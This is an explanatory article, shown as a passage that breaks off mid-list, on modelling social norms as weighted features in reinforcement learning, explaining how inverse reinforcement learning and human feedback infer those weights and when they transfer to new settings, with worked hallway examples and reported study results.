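# Norms as Weighted Features of the State: How They Are Learned and When They Transfer

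## What does it mean to write a norm as a weighted sum of features?

A norm is a rule for behaviour that the members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Examples are keeping to the right in a corridor, as people do in many buildings, and leaving some space around a stranger. People who learn such a rule in one building can usually follow it in the next. Researchers who want a robot to do the same, or who want to model how people do it, have to decide what the learner stores.

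An agent (a robot, a program or a simulated person) could store the norm of staying off the left-hand side as a list of actions, such as two steps forward, one to the right, then seven more forward. Or it could store a number that counts against being on the left-hand side, and work out its actions afresh wherever it is. The number is a *weight*, and the measurable fact it attaches to, here being on the left-hand side, is a *feature*. The weighted form comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

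### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in. For a robot crossing a hall, a state records where the robot and the people are. Its *actions* are what the agent can do in a state, such as stepping forward or waiting. A *transition law*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a step forward nearly always moves the robot one square on a dry floor but sometimes fails to on a wet one. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

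A *reward function* R(s) gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, set γ to 0.95, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from following it.

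An agent that has the reward function and the transition law can compute the best policy, at least in small problems, so it doesn't need to store the policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They were right to call this a presupposition, because although a reward function's succinctness is easy to see, whether it transfers depends on what went into it.

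### Features, weights and the norm reward

Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that the agent can compute from the state, for instance 1 if it is on the left-hand side and 0 otherwise. Let θ be a list of weights of the same length. The *norm reward* multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

R_norm(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

A negative weight counts against a state and a positive one in its favour. Ho and colleagues, who proposed this as a model of how people represent norms and tried it out on pairs of players in grid games, add it to whatever the agent wants on its own account:

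Rᵢ(s) = R_task,i(s) + R_norm(s)

The subscript i labels the agent. The task reward has this subscript because each agent may have its own task. The norm reward has no subscript because everyone in the community shares it, and each member knows that the others will act on it. Ho and colleagues object that earlier computational models mostly drew norms from a small set of single actions, such as "cooperate" or "defect", and so did not separate a norm from the movements that carry it out. That works badly for a rule like "curb your dog", which doesn't correspond to any fixed series of movements.

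Adding up weighted features assumes that a step on the left carries the same penalty in an empty corridor as in a crowded one. If that is wrong, someone has to add a feature such as "on the left while a person is approaching", and a weighted sum can then represent the norm. Linearity therefore restricts less than it first seems to, but whether the sum captures a norm depends largely on the choice of features.

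The weights express trade-offs, which people are poor at stating outright. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning responds to this difficulty by inferring the weights from observed behaviour.

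### Two routes across a hall

Suppose a robot must cross a hall to reach a door. Three features matter: the number of steps on the left side, the number of steps near a person, and the total number of steps. Their true weights are (−2, −5, −1). The −2 and −5 represent the norms of keeping right and keeping clear of people, and the −1 represents the robot's task of arriving soon. Because the task reward here is also a weight on a feature, all three weights fit into a single list θ. Without discounting, a route's score is the sum of each feature's count times its weight.

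| Route | Steps on the left | Steps near a person | Steps taken | Task reward | Norm reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 8 | −8 | −8 | −16 |

Route A is the right choice because it scores one point higher than B. A robot without norms would take B, which is shorter. The weights act as exchange rates between features, so one step near a person lowers the score as much as five extra steps, or two and a half steps on the left. When the totals are this close, a modest error in one weight is enough to reverse the choice. If the weight on the left side were −1.5, B would score −14 and be the better route.

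The signs of the weights also matter. If the robot received a reward of 2 for each step on the right instead of a penalty of 2 for each step on the left, every additional step on the right would earn a net 1, because the penalty for taking a step is only 1. The robot would then do best by pacing up and down forever and never reaching the door. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that an agent rewarded for mere compliance could collect endless reward for the countless prohibitions it happens not to be breaking. They would penalize violations and give no reward for compliance, as in the table.

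### Why value equals weights times counts

The totals in the table depend only on how often each feature occurred. The order of the steps made no difference. Something similar holds for any policy, including one whose results depend on chance, and the proof takes three lines in Abbeel and Ng's paper. It starts from the definition of the value of a policy π as an expected discounted sum:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

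If the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(sₜ) can take its place:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ) ]

The weights are the same at every step and however chance falls out, so they can move outside both the sum and the expectation:

V(π) = θ · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = θ·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the list of *feature counts*, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Abbeel and Ng call them "feature expectations" and write w for the weights. If the person beside route A were there only half the time, the expected count of steps near a person would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the route's value would be −12.5. If the task reward is not a weighted sum of features, the identity still holds for the norm part, and the value of the task is added to it.

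Two policies with the same feature counts are therefore equally good under any weights. The identity also separates the feature counts μ from the weights θ. The shape of the hall, the positions of the people and the slipperiness of the floor affect μ but not θ. A robot that moves to another building has to work out new counts, but it can multiply them by the old weights.

### What happens in a hall of another shape

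Now suppose the robot had stored route A as ten moves. Replaying them works in the same hall with the person in the same place, but in an L-shaped hall they take the robot into a wall. A complete policy for the old hall is more flexible than a single route, since it covers every square, but it has no entries for the squares of a different hall. Abbeel and Ng observed that blindly following an expert's path also fails on highways, because the traffic is different each time. One of their baselines copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and picked an action at random in all other states, so in a new building it would act at random everywhere.

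With the weights, the robot can compare routes it has never seen. Suppose keeping right around the bend takes 13 steps, and cutting the corner takes 9, of which 3 are on the left, with nobody nearby in either case. The scores are −13 and −15, so the robot keeps right. To compute these scores, it needs a map of the new hall and a way to determine which steps are on the left-hand side. In a corridor, left means left of the direction of travel, but a round atrium with six exits may not have a left-hand side.

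Malle and colleagues, who study norms in people and robots, doubt that norms should be attached to states. A robot can deliver a message politely or bluntly, and both end in the state "message delivered". This is easy to fix because, as Abbeel and Ng remark, a feature can depend on both the state and the action, so "spoke politely" can have its own weight. Malle and colleagues also argue that a norm guides even an agent that has no idea what its action will bring about. For example, a nurse's robot can announce itself at the door of a patient's room without predicting what follows. A weight on announcing partly covers this case, because it counts immediately, whatever the next state. But the robot still needs predictions to compare announcing itself with everything else it might do.

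Malle and colleagues also object to the units. Time and energy are easy to measure, but a reward for politeness is an invented number that may change when people reconsider. They would instead treat efficiency as one more norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3 on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. This may well be a better way to question people, but it still requires a common scale. Somebody has to find out that one step near a person is as bad as five extra steps, whether the units are reward or obligation.

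### Norms, preferences and goals

A weight of −2 could represent either a norm or a personal preference. A robot whose owner disliked the left-hand wall could have the same weight and would move in the same way. Malle and colleagues raise this objection to reinforcement learning in general, because a single undivided reward function mixes personal preferences with a community's norms. They point out that many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand it of each other. People do demand that others queue for the coffee. A goal, such as reaching the door, differs from both because the agent pursues it on its own account, and it belongs in the task reward.

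The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most exact account of the difference in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She defines a social norm relative to a population and a type of situation. A rule is a social norm if enough members of the population know that it exists and applies to such situations, and prefer to conform if they believe that enough others conform (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect them to conform, perhaps with sanctions (a *normative expectation*). The norm exists as long as enough people have this conditional preference, and it is *followed* when enough of them also have both expectations.

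The test is to ask what someone would do if others stopped. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so brushing is a habit. She would not ask for a salary in line with her education if she expected her colleagues to go by seniority. Some experimental evidence supports the conditional part. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011, last revised 2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which Bicchieri and Xiao told people who were about to divide money with a stranger what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants thought one ought to do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, only the message about what others had done affected the division. This was one laboratory game with small stakes, but the result is what one would expect if people's willingness to follow a norm depends on seeing it followed.

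Under this strict definition, keeping to the right is not a social norm. Bicchieri classifies traffic rules as conventions, which solve problems where everybody wants to coordinate and nobody gains by deviating. Social norms are for cases where self-interest gives people a reason to deviate. The robot's detour around a person is closer to a social norm, because it takes the robot extra steps. Ho and colleagues use "norm" more broadly, for any instruction that individuals follow and expect others to follow, so both rules in the hall qualify.

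Bicchieri's account exposes a weakness in the formula. With a fixed θ, the robot keeps right even if everyone else has stopped doing so. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) reserves this unconditional commitment for moral norms, where "everybody else did it" is no excuse. The encyclopedia entry raises a similar problem with economists' models that put other people's welfare into a fixed utility function. Some of these models cannot represent a person who will clean the shared bathroom as long as the roommates do. In Ho and colleagues' model, each agent infers θ from the group's history, so the inferred weights change if the group's behavior changes. A robot that learns its weights once and then freezes them is in effect treating a social norm as a moral norm or a personal preference.

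Behaviour alone can also mislead an observer trying to infer a norm. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. An observer who recorded only their actions would see people repairing roofs at night but miss the norm of reciprocity that explains why.

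### Four kinds of new situation

When people ask whether a learned norm "transfers", they may be asking about any of four changes, and the weights work better after some of these changes than after others.

With a **new layout or transition law**, as in the L-shaped hall, only the feature counts change. If a wet floor can make the robot slide sideways during a step, routes that pass close to people have a higher expected count of steps near a person, so the robot stays farther from people even though its weights are unchanged.

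With a **new goal**, the task reward changes and the norm reward stays the same. Suppose the next errand is urgent, so each step subtracts 3 from the task reward instead of 1. Route B now has the highest total reward, although no norm has changed. The practical reason for keeping the two rewards separate is that a learner that has inferred only their total cannot remove the old task reward from it.

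In a **new context**, the people are the same, but the circumstances change which norms apply or how much a feature matters. If the hall fills with frail patients, a step near a person might carry a penalty of 8. Bicchieri's examples are a norm of revenge that doesn't apply when the death was an accident, and a norm of returning gifts that doesn't apply to bribes. Norms seem to depend on context often. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library or a beach and asked them to type what one is supposed to do, or not allowed to do, there. For each of eight scenes, they kept the ten most frequent prescriptions and the ten most frequent prohibitions. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. These counts probably exaggerate how much norms depend on context, since a norm that people don't mention in sixty seconds may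 still apply. When the researchers showed 100 people a scene with prescriptions taken from other scenes and asked whether they applied, people rejected them only about half the time.

A new community may share every feature but weight them differently. For example, in a building where people keep left, each step on the right carries a penalty of 2. Every step is on one side or the other, so the number of steps on the right equals the total number of steps minus the number on the left. The original three features can therefore express the new norm with the weights (2, −5, −3).

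| Change | Weights | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −5, −1) | −15 | −16 | A |
| Urgent errand | (−2, −5, −3) | −35 | −32 | B |
| Frail patients in the hall | (−2, −8, −1) | −18 | −16 | B |
| Community that keeps left | (2, −5, −3) | −35 | −16 | B |

A robot cannot always tell whether it needs to learn new weights. If it enters a hall and sees everyone walking on the left, it may be in a community with the opposite rule, in which case it should learn new weights. Or a cleaner may have just mopped the right-hand side, and the old weights will be correct again in ten minutes. Malle and colleagues put misreading the context first among the mistakes they expect a norm-following robot to make, and they propose that a human teacher tell the robot where it is.

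## How are the weights learned from what people do and say?

The robot in the hall knew its weights and used them to choose a route. A robot new to the building can see which routes people take but must infer the weights behind their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is designed for this problem. Ng and Russell (2000) worked it out for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has either the complete policy of an *expert*, the person whose behaviour it studies, or, more realistically, a set of recorded routes, and it must find a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal.

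Usually many reward functions explain the same behavior, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy. Suppose someone crosses the hall by route A (10 steps, one near a person) instead of route B (8 steps, four on the left). The true weights (−2, −5, −1) explain this choice. So do the weights (−1, 0, −1) of someone who keeps right and doesn't care about being near people, since A then scores −10 and B −12. The weights (0, 3, −1) of someone who enjoys company also work, with scores of −7 for A and −8 for B. Even (0, 0, 0) works, because it makes all routes equally good.

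Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, and they show that linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find it efficiently. This gives a way to choose among reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well, but people's real reasons need not be the ones that make their behaviour look most clearly best.

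### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoid the difficulty by asking for less. A robot that matches the expert's feature counts does as well as the expert, even under the expert's unknown weights. An approximate match is nearly as good. If μ_E stands for the expert's counts and θ has length at most 1, then

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

If the counts differ by at most ε, so do the values. Abbeel and Ng therefore search for a policy with the right counts, as follows:

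1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a designer can look through the collected policies and pick a good one. Or the robot can choose a policy at random before each trip, with the odds set so that its average counts come close to the expert's.

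Suppose the expert in the hall takes route A and the learner's first policy is route B. Subtracting B's counts from A's gives (0, 1, 10) − (4, 0, 8) = (−4, 1, 2), and the widest margin lies in that direction. Under the weights (−4, 1, 2), A scores 21 and B scores 0. If these are the only two routes, the learner switches to A, matches the expert exactly and stops, even though its weights reward walking close to people and taking extra steps. With more routes available, the learner would next try pacing up and down beside the person. Pacing produces counts far from the expert's, so another round would correct the weights somewhat. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers the policy's performance and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

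They also prove how much evidence is enough. With k features, each between 0 and 1, the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number m of demonstrations satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For three features, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 11,500 demonstrations. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Abbeel and Ng built a simulated highway on which the learner's car always went faster than the traffic, and one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, including the verge on either side, and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds for each style, they picked a policy by inspection. They judged by eye that it reproduced the style in every case, since they had no true reward with which to score the policies.

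The learned weights mostly make sense. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 in the "nice" style and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The weight on the middle lane was +0.813, but the weight on collisions was slightly positive, at +0.009, even though this driver was not trying to hit anyone.

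The guarantee assumes that the features include everything the expert cares about. If the true reward depends on something else, the loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out. For example, if the only feature is distance from the left wall, a person who walks down the middle of a corridor has the same average distance as a robot that tosses a coin each morning and walks along one wall or the other all day.

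### Making better routes more probable

People are also inconsistent. Someone who usually takes route A will sometimes take B, and then no single fixed route matches their average counts. Many mixtures of policies do, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose by a principle from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the observed average counts, they take the one with the greatest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. If n(r) is the list of feature counts along route r, this distribution has the form

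P(r) = exp(θ·n(r)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·n(r)) over all possible routes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal scores are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others. Under the true weights route A is one point ahead of B, so the model predicts that people take it 73 per cent of the time.

To fit the weights, the learner looks for those that make the observed routes most probable. The logarithm of a route's probability has two terms:

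log P(r) = θ·n(r) − log Z(θ)

If one weight increases slightly, the first term changes in proportion to the route's count of that feature. The second changes in proportion to the expected count, which is the model's average over all routes. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is therefore the observed counts minus the expected counts. A weight goes up when people meet the feature more often than the model predicts and down when they meet it less often. At the best weights the two counts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. If the result of each action is certain, the search cannot get stuck on a false peak.

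The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts without listing every route. They first work backwards from the end of the trip and compute, for each state, the sum of exp(score) over all ways of continuing. The relative sizes of these sums give the probability of each action. They then work forwards from the start and compute how often someone acting with these probabilities would visit each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected counts. For a slippery floor the method is only approximate, because it assumes that chance has little effect on people's choices.

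### One learning step in the hall

Suppose the learner is given the fact that people want to arrive soon, and its weight per step is fixed at −1. It has no data on the two norms, so its starting weights are (0, 0, −1). Route A scores −10 and route B scores −8, which gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 and B a probability of 0.88. The learner then observes a person taking A.

| | Steps on the left | Steps near a person |
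|---|---|---|
| Observed count (route A) | 0 | 1 |
| Expected count (0.12 × A + 0.88 × B) | 3.52 | 0.12 |
| Gradient | −3.52 | +0.88 |
| Weight after a step of size 0.5 | −1.76 | +0.44 |

The weight on the left side has moved close to its true value of −2. The weight on being near a person has moved the wrong way because route A happened to pass someone. The route included one step near a person, more than the learner's predicted average, so the update raised the weight. The learner now gives route A a probability above 0.99, which fits the observed behavior.

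Watching more people cross the same hall would not help. The two routes always differ by four steps on the left and one near a person, so every update changes the two weights in the ratio −4 to 1. If 73 out of 100 people took A, as the true weights predict, the learner would settle at about (−0.71, +0.18, −1). These weights reproduce the 73 per cent, but in other places they would draw a robot towards people. If everyone took A, the weights would grow without limit, because no finite weights give a route a probability of 1. Ziebart and colleagues use an optimization method that in effect penalizes large weights.

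Seeing one walk in a different hall does help. Suppose the second hall has two routes, both of which stay off the left side. Route C takes 10 steps and passes one person, while route D takes 13 steps and passes nobody. With the weights (−1.76, +0.44, −1), the model gives C a probability of 0.97. If the learner then sees someone take D, the gradient for being near a person is −0.97, and another half-step lowers that weight to −0.04, which roughly undoes the error.

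Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on Pittsburgh taxis. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers over twelve weeks and used 22 counts to describe each stretch of road by its type, speed, number of lanes and the turns at junctions. The researchers assumed that the weights did not depend on the driver's destination, so they learned one set of weights from all the training trips. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

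| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities for each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences are statistically significant but modest. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts most of the distance they drive, and the learned weights add about six percentage points. Still, the data came from people making real trips, and one set of weights served for thousands of different trips, though all in the same city.

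### Keeping several hypotheses open

After one walk in the first hall, the honest conclusion is that several sets of weights remain possible. Gradient ascent returns only one of them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead. They begin with a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before any observation, and update it by Bayes' theorem:

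P(R | observations) ∝ P(observations | R) · P(R)

For the middle term, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(α·Q*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the highest total reward the expert can expect after taking that action, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. They give each state its own unknown reward, which a robot could not use in another building, but the same calculation works for weights on features.

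Suppose α = 1 and the learner considers only the three explanations of route A from the beginning of this section, to which it assigns equal prior probability. It then observes one person take route A in the first hall and another take route D in the second.

| Explanation | Weights | At the start | After seeing A | After seeing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right, indifferent to people | (−1, 0, −1) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
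| Keeps right and keeps clear of people | (−2, −5, −1) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Enjoys company | (0, 3, −1) | 0.33 | 0.31 | less than 0.01 |

The first walk hardly changes the probabilities, but the second leaves little doubt that the walker avoids people, because someone who doesn't would be unlikely to walk three extra steps around them. A learner with such a table can tell that it doesn't yet know enough, and could ask a question or look for a hall where the walker's route would reveal more. A real learner would need to consider far more than three sets of weights, and this one did well partly because the correct set was among the three.

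The robot still has to act before it is certain of the weights. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the *average* reward function. After the first walk, the average weights are about (−1.0, −0.6, −1), so the robot would mildly avoid people, even though it is equally likely that the person strongly dislikes passing people or seeks them out.

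When there are many states, nobody can compute the average directly, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from random samples. Their program moves through the space of reward functions in small steps, visits the more probable ones more often, and updates the best policy only when a step changes it. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method came closer to both the true reward and the best behaviour than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

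Ziebart and colleagues object to assigning probabilities action by action. Suppose three roads to a destination have the same reward, but two of them share the first stretch. A driver who chooses evenly at each fork takes the separate road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a probability of one third. The objection is sound, but the difference had only a small effect on the taxi predictions, where the turn-by-turn model came within about three percentage points of the maximum-entropy model on both measures.

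### Instructions, praise and criticism

A learner that only watches has to wait for someone to walk through a hall where their behavior is informative. A teacher can speed up learning by telling the learner what to do or by commenting on what it has just done. Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, found that people teaching norms to a simulated robot used both methods, depending on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was progressing. The researchers treat the norms of a context as a reward function and use both kinds of teaching to estimate it.

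A companion report, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), explains how the weights are updated. The robot computes a probability for each action from its current weights. After an instruction, it changes the weights to make the instructed action more probable. After an evaluation, it changes them in proportion to the score, making the action it has just taken more probable if the score was positive and less probable if it was negative.

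In the first hall, where the robot chooses once between two routes, the instruction "take route A" gives the same gradient as seeing someone take A, (−3.52, +0.88). If the robot takes B and receives a score of −1, the gradient is (−0.48, +0.12). This points in the same direction, since rejecting one of two routes amounts to recommending the other, but it is about a seventh as long. In both cases the weight on being near a person still moves the wrong way, because the teacher has corrected the robot's behaviour without giving the reason.

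Hsiung and colleagues tried this with programs as teachers, on a grid of 5 by 10 cells in five colours, where the robot had to reach the goal colour and stay off prohibited ones. When teachers scored the robot's whole current policy by its long-term consequences, robots that looked far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted robots broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. When teachers instead compared only the latest action with ideal behaviour and penalized violations at once, robots that looked ahead reached the goal with few violations.

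When the programs mixed instruction with this second kind of evaluation, more instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to help robots reach the goal. Hsiung and colleagues judged 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation the best compromise, although the exact mix had only a modest effect. People may get better results because they choose between instruction and evaluation with the learner's progress in mind, but that could not be tested in this simulation because the programs chose at random.

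Rosen and colleagues also ran their learner in a grid world, where a robot that responded to both kinds of teaching could learn to reach its goal with few norm violations. It learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable without directing each move inside them. This makes sense because "stay out of this room" applies to every cell of the room at once, which comes close to stating a feature and the sign of its weight.

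### Learning from remarks

Ordinary language also lets a teacher name the feature. "Not so close to her!" expresses disapproval and identifies what was wrong. *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) presents learners that can use such remarks however people phrase them. The method first identifies which features a remark is about and how positive or negative the remark is. It then fits a regression that predicts the sentiment from the features, and uses the coefficients as the weights.

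In the hall example, "not so close to her" would give a negative score to the feature of being near a person and lower only that weight. A vague "well done" after route A would apply to everything on the route, including the step past the person. As with a demonstration, the learner couldn't tell which features of the route mattered.

Sumers and colleagues first recorded people teaching other people in a cooperative task, then repeated the experiment with human teachers and three artificial learners. A "literal" learner took the sentiment at face value, a "pragmatic" one also considered what speakers leave implicit, and a neural network learned from examples to predict rewards directly from the teaching. All three learned from live human feedback. The network's performance came close to the literal learner's, and the pragmatic learner's came close to a human's. Tests with human teachers provide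 stronger evidence than tests with simulated ones, but this experiment covered only one task. Tone probably reveals the sign of a weight better than its size. For example, the robot can't tell from a sharp "not so close!" whether to walk two extra steps or ten.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions about what to do from descriptions of the reward. "Take route A" is an instruction, and "people here keep off the left-hand side" is a description. The paper's model of one-off choices shows that instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy. A robot that crosses one hall under supervision needs only the route, but the description is more useful to a robot that will soon cross other halls alone.

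### Many kinds of feedback, one reward

In practice, a robot might see a few demonstrations, receive some ratings and occasionally have someone press its stop button. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, studied how to learn from such varied feedback, using a separate reward model for each type and combining the models afterwards. That raises the question of how much each model should count. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat every piece of feedback as evidence about one shared reward function, as in Bayesian IRL, and give each type its own formula for how probable the feedback would be:

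- **Comparisons.** The probability that someone prefers one route to another depends on the difference between their scores. With the true weights and average noise, a person in the first hall would prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time.
- **Demonstrations.** Baur and colleagues use the same formula as Ramachandran and Amir.
- **Ratings.** A route gets three stars, say, if its score plus some random error falls between two thresholds. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, since people may be reluctant to give top marks.
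- **Stops.** The chance that a supervisor intervenes at a given moment is 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated loss), where λ measures the supervisor's strictness. A robot that has set off on route B has lost one point relative to A. If λ is 0.5 and past mistakes don't fade, the supervisor stops it with a probability of 39 per cent at each step.

Multiplying these probabilities by the prior gives the combined distribution over rewards. Baur and colleagues approximate it with a neural network that outputs an average reward and an uncertainty for each state and action. The network replaces the short list of weights, although the four formulas would work equally well if the reward were θ·φ(s).

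They tested the method with simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. In the results below, 0 is the performance of random behaviour and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Ratings only | Stops only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
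| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Demonstrations alone did better than combined feedback in Acrobot and LunarLander, so Baur and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their plain-language summary of *MAVRL* that combining feedback reliably beat any single type. The combined learner also received more feedback in total. When the researchers held the total constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the control tasks, but a single informative type often did better in the grids. The joint method has a clearer advantage over averaging separately trained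 models, which scored far lower, at 54.9 in the cliff grid and 47.3 in the trap grid.

Good behaviour again did not require an accurate reward. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (the maximum). With all four types, the distance was between 0.38 and 0.52 in the three grids, but the resulting policies still scored at least 95.

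With this method, nobody has to decide by hand how much each type of feedback counts, but it still needs assumptions about how reliable people are. When a simulated demonstrator's reliability differed from what the learner assumed, the score in the cliff grid fell from 80.4 to 15.0 with demonstrations alone, and from 100 to 38.1 with all four types of feedback. Wrong assumptions about the reliability of ratings or stops did not lower the score there when the other types were available. A robot learning norms in a real building would have to use the same behaviour both to infer the weights and to estimate how consistently the people around it follow the norms.

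## Do people learn shared norms this way?

Ho and colleagues offered weighted features as an account of human psychology, so they had to explain how two people who cannot talk come to follow the same norm. They suggest that each person does inverse reinforcement learning on the group. The learner in the previous section looked for weights that explain one walker's routes. A player in Ho and colleagues' games looks for weights that explain what both players did, as if a single mind had steered the two of them. Formally, each player picks the most probable norm reward given the history H of states and joint actions:

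R_norm = argmax P(R_norm | H)

Both players have seen the same history and reason about it in the same way, so they should arrive at the same θ, and each can count on the other to have done so.

### Passing in a hallway

The first game takes place on a grid five squares long and three rows deep. The players start at opposite ends of the middle row, each on the other's goal. On every turn, both players simultaneously move one square or wait. If they try to enter the same square or to swap places, they collide and stay where they were. The round ends when either player reaches a goal, and they win only if both arrive on the same turn. The quickest solutions take six steps, with the players passing each other on different rows.

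The model has six features, which record whether each player is above, level with or below the row of their own goal. Each feature has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 3⁶ = 729 possible norms.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly such a learner settles on a norm. Suppose that player 1 passes in the middle and player 2 passes on top. If no norm exists and the players choose evenly among the six workable pairs of rows, this outcome has a probability of 1/6. If the norm only favours player 2 being on top, two pairs of rows fit it, and the probability is 1/2. If it also favours player 1 being in the middle, only this outcome fits, and the probability is 1. One success is therefore 6 times as probable under the most specific norm as under no norm, and two identical successes are 36 times as probable. A pair that reasons this way should keep its rows and rarely collide.

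Ho and colleagues compared this with a *best-response* model, in which a player counts what the partner did in each position, gives less weight to older rounds, and plans the best reply to the predicted behaviour. The player doesn't think about the group, and assumes that the partner does not reason about them in return. Ho and colleagues did not model deeper reasoning because earlier experiments had found that people seldom reason more than one or two levels deep.

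After the same first success, a best-responding player 1 expects player 2 to take the top row again. The middle and bottom rows are equally good replies, so player 1 picks one at random. Player 2 expects player 1 to take the middle row again, and so picks at random between top and bottom. The players keep their rows a quarter of the time, move to another workable pair of rows half the time, and collide on the bottom row a quarter of the time. The decaying memory changes these numbers somewhat in the simulations, but the model still predicts frequent switching and a fair number of collisions.

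Ho and colleagues recruited 25 pairs online to play 20 rounds each. They excluded one pair because of missing data and another because it won half its rounds or fewer. The 23 pairs they analysed won 17.5 rounds on average, 15.2 of them in the minimum six steps.

- **Switching.** Players changed their row from one round to the next in 14 per cent of rounds. That rate did not differ significantly from the norm-learning simulations and was far below the best-response simulations.
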